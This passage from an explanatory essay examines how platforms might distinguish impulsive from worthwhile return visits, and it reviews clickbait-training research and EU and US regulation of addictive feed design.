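Return visits may reveal more if a platform looks at when people come back. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues proposed a way to separate visits people make on impulse from visits they make because earlier ones were worthwhile. They assume that an impulsive urge to return fades quickly, while the effect of a useful session lasts longer.

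Their model treats each session as temporarily raising the rate at which the user comes back:

rate of visits = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁ exp(−β₁t) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂t) ]

Here μ is the user's base rate, the sum runs over past sessions, and t is the time since each one. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are the extra visits that a session prompts through impulse and through usefulness. The β's, unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann model, measure how fast each effect fades, and β₁ is larger than β₂.

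Suppose t is measured in days, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. A moreish session has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and a useful session has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4.

| Extra visits prompted directly | Moreish session | Useful session |
|---|---|---|
| Within a day | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Later | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both sessions bring the user back equally often, so the platform has to use the timing of return visits to tell them apart. The useful session prompts more than three times as many visits after the first day. The method compares many sessions with different content to estimate which kinds of item the user finds moreish and which they find useful. The platform can then rank items by usefulness alone.

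Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects if their assumptions hold. One assumption is that what the user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before. Real feeds violate it because they constantly respond to people's behaviour. The model also leaves out long-term addiction, in which people might keep returning regardless of their experience.

The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data generated from their own model. In these tests, it recovered the simulated user's preferences and found the most useful items. When impulse and usefulness conflicted, ranking by both together was far less useful to the user. But when the effects of impulse and usefulness faded at the same speed, the method's estimates of the user's preferences had very large errors.

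The amount of data is another obstacle. The test of different fading speeds used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, or about a million visits by one simulated user. Somebody who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits. The method may work with fewer. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest pooling users who behave alike, but pooling would blur the differences between them.

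Curiosity doesn't always fade quickly. *Dallas* kept viewers wondering for eight months, and a weekly serial can bring people back long after an impulse to scroll would have passed. The method would wrongly count much of that as lasting value. It could also undervalue the video on fixing a tap, since a viewer with a working tap has no reason to return. A platform using the method would need to check some of its estimates against what users thought of their visits.

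### Previews, stopping points and limits

A platform can change the conditions under which people choose instead of improving the signal. For example, it can show a preview that supplies some of the missing information before the click. Facebook's 2014 update took a small step in this direction by favouring links displayed with a picture, a headline and some text, such as the start of the article. El-Arini and Tang reported that these links got twice as many clicks as links in photo captions. The extra text may not have been the reason, since the format was also easier to click on a phone, but the result shows that a more informative format need not reduce a publisher's traffic.

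Publishers write the opening lines as well as the headline, so they can make the preview another teaser. A preview protects readers only if it contains the fact that the headline leaves out. A person or system other than the publisher might have to write it, and could get the article wrong.

Stopping points let people consider whether to continue. A feed could stop after 20 posts and require a tap to load more, as pages of search results do. The Netflix experiment suggests that even one tap can matter. But a platform that chooses where to stop can put its most tempting post just beyond the button, or show half of it. A fixed number of posts, or a stopping point that the user chooses, would be harder to exploit.

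Self-set limits let people decide while they are calm. The phone limits that Allcott and colleagues tested did this by delaying any change until the following day. If one tap on "15 more minutes" removes the limit, people have to decide again at 11 p.m., when the temptation is strongest. The timing of a limit could also matter, because interrupting a story leaves the viewer with an open question, and people tend to resume things they haven't finished. For a serial that always ends on a cliffhanger, the best time to stop may be ten minutes into the next episode, once the previous cliffhanger is resolved.

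### Teaching readers to spot clickbait

Training readers requires no cooperation from platforms or publishers. Wasike tested this approach on 858 American social media users. They saw ten headlines, decided which were clickbait and rated how likely they were to click on, read and share each story. A randomly chosen group then read a short tutorial on four clickbait techniques, such as using "he" without naming the person. The others read one on the opening sentences of news stories. Everyone then judged ten new headlines.

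| Average score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines classified correctly, clickbait training | 5.64 out of 10 | 5.90 |
| Headlines classified correctly, other training | 5.68 out of 10 | 5.84 |
| Willingness to engage, clickbait training | 2.99 out of 5 | 2.85 |
| Willingness to engage, other training | 2.83 out of 5 | 2.79 |

At the start, people were only slightly better than chance at telling clickbait from ordinary headlines, and the training did not significantly improve their overall score. It did help them recognize clickbait headlines, raising the average number correct from 3.10 to 3.36. Since their overall score rose by the same 0.26, they were no more likely than before to mistake an ordinary headline for clickbait.

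Willingness to engage fell by 0.14 points after the clickbait training and by 0.04 after the other tutorial. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it came from reading and sharing. The training had no significant effect on clicking, the behaviour curiosity gap headlines are designed to produce.

Participants reported what they would do only minutes after a single lesson, so the effect on real behaviour could be even smaller. Longer training might have a larger effect. Wasike also found that people who followed the news more often and with more interest were more willing to engage with clickbait, even though they knew slightly more about how news works. Knowledge may help most when the reader isn't very curious.

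### European law

The European Union has gone furthest in treating engagement features as a legal problem. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, which enforces the act against these platforms, issued three preliminary findings on feed design in 2026.

In February the European Commission found TikTok in breach. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the Commission objected to infinite scroll for "rewarding" people with new content and pushing them into "autopilot mode". It could fine TikTok's owner, ByteDance, up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or about $11 billion if turnover reached the $186 billion the company reportedly hoped for in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them.

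In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, reports that the Commission wanted Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion. The Netflix experiment supports the concern about autopilot, but the evidence that infinite scroll is itself rewarding is much weaker.

The November finding concerned TikTok's recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness or body image. This is close to the inference error described earlier. A teenager may watch a video about self-harm out of worry or curiosity, and a system that treats viewing as a preference will recommend similar videos. Disabling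 infinite scroll wouldn't correct that error. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that reform needs binding rules rather than quick fixes.

Such rules may be coming. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty new obligations. It is not yet law, and neither the European Parliament nor the governments in the Council have taken a position (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), this proposal and the recently proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

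Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Digital Fairness Act* that the act would let people turn off addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. The phone experiment gives some support to both views, because most people who had limits used them, but only after surveys had guided them through the set-up. An off switch also wouldn't help people who never find it. If the features were off by default, people who enjoy autoplay could still turn it on.

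The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU. The figure covers the whole proposal, which also deals with subscriptions, influencer marketing and personalized prices, so it doesn't show how much people would gain from changes to feeds.

On the day of the proposal, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Addictive online design* (2026), a review of common features, the psychology behind them, the risks to users and the effectiveness of different policy measures. It also covers gaps in the evidence and points of debate. Experiments like the one on Netflix could fill some of those gaps. Before a ban takes effect, a regulator could ask a platform to switch off infinite scroll for a random group of users and report their viewing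 time and satisfaction.

### American courts and state laws

A US jury has ruled on some of the same features. K.G.M., a young Californian identified in court by her initials, sued Meta and YouTube, saying that their products had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Her lawyers focused on design because federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million. The verdict concerned harm to one person from several features together, so it can't show how much infinite scroll or autoplay contributes to other people's use.

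State legislatures have focused on personalization. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Broadly, these are feeds that use information about the user to choose or rank posts. Technology companies have challenged such laws as restrictions on speech.

Under a law that restricts personalized feeds for minors, a teenager could still have a chronological feed of accounts they follow. This feed would stop a ranking system from learning which teasers work on them, but it would still contain teasers and could still scroll without end. Chronological order also lets creators get more attention by posting more often.
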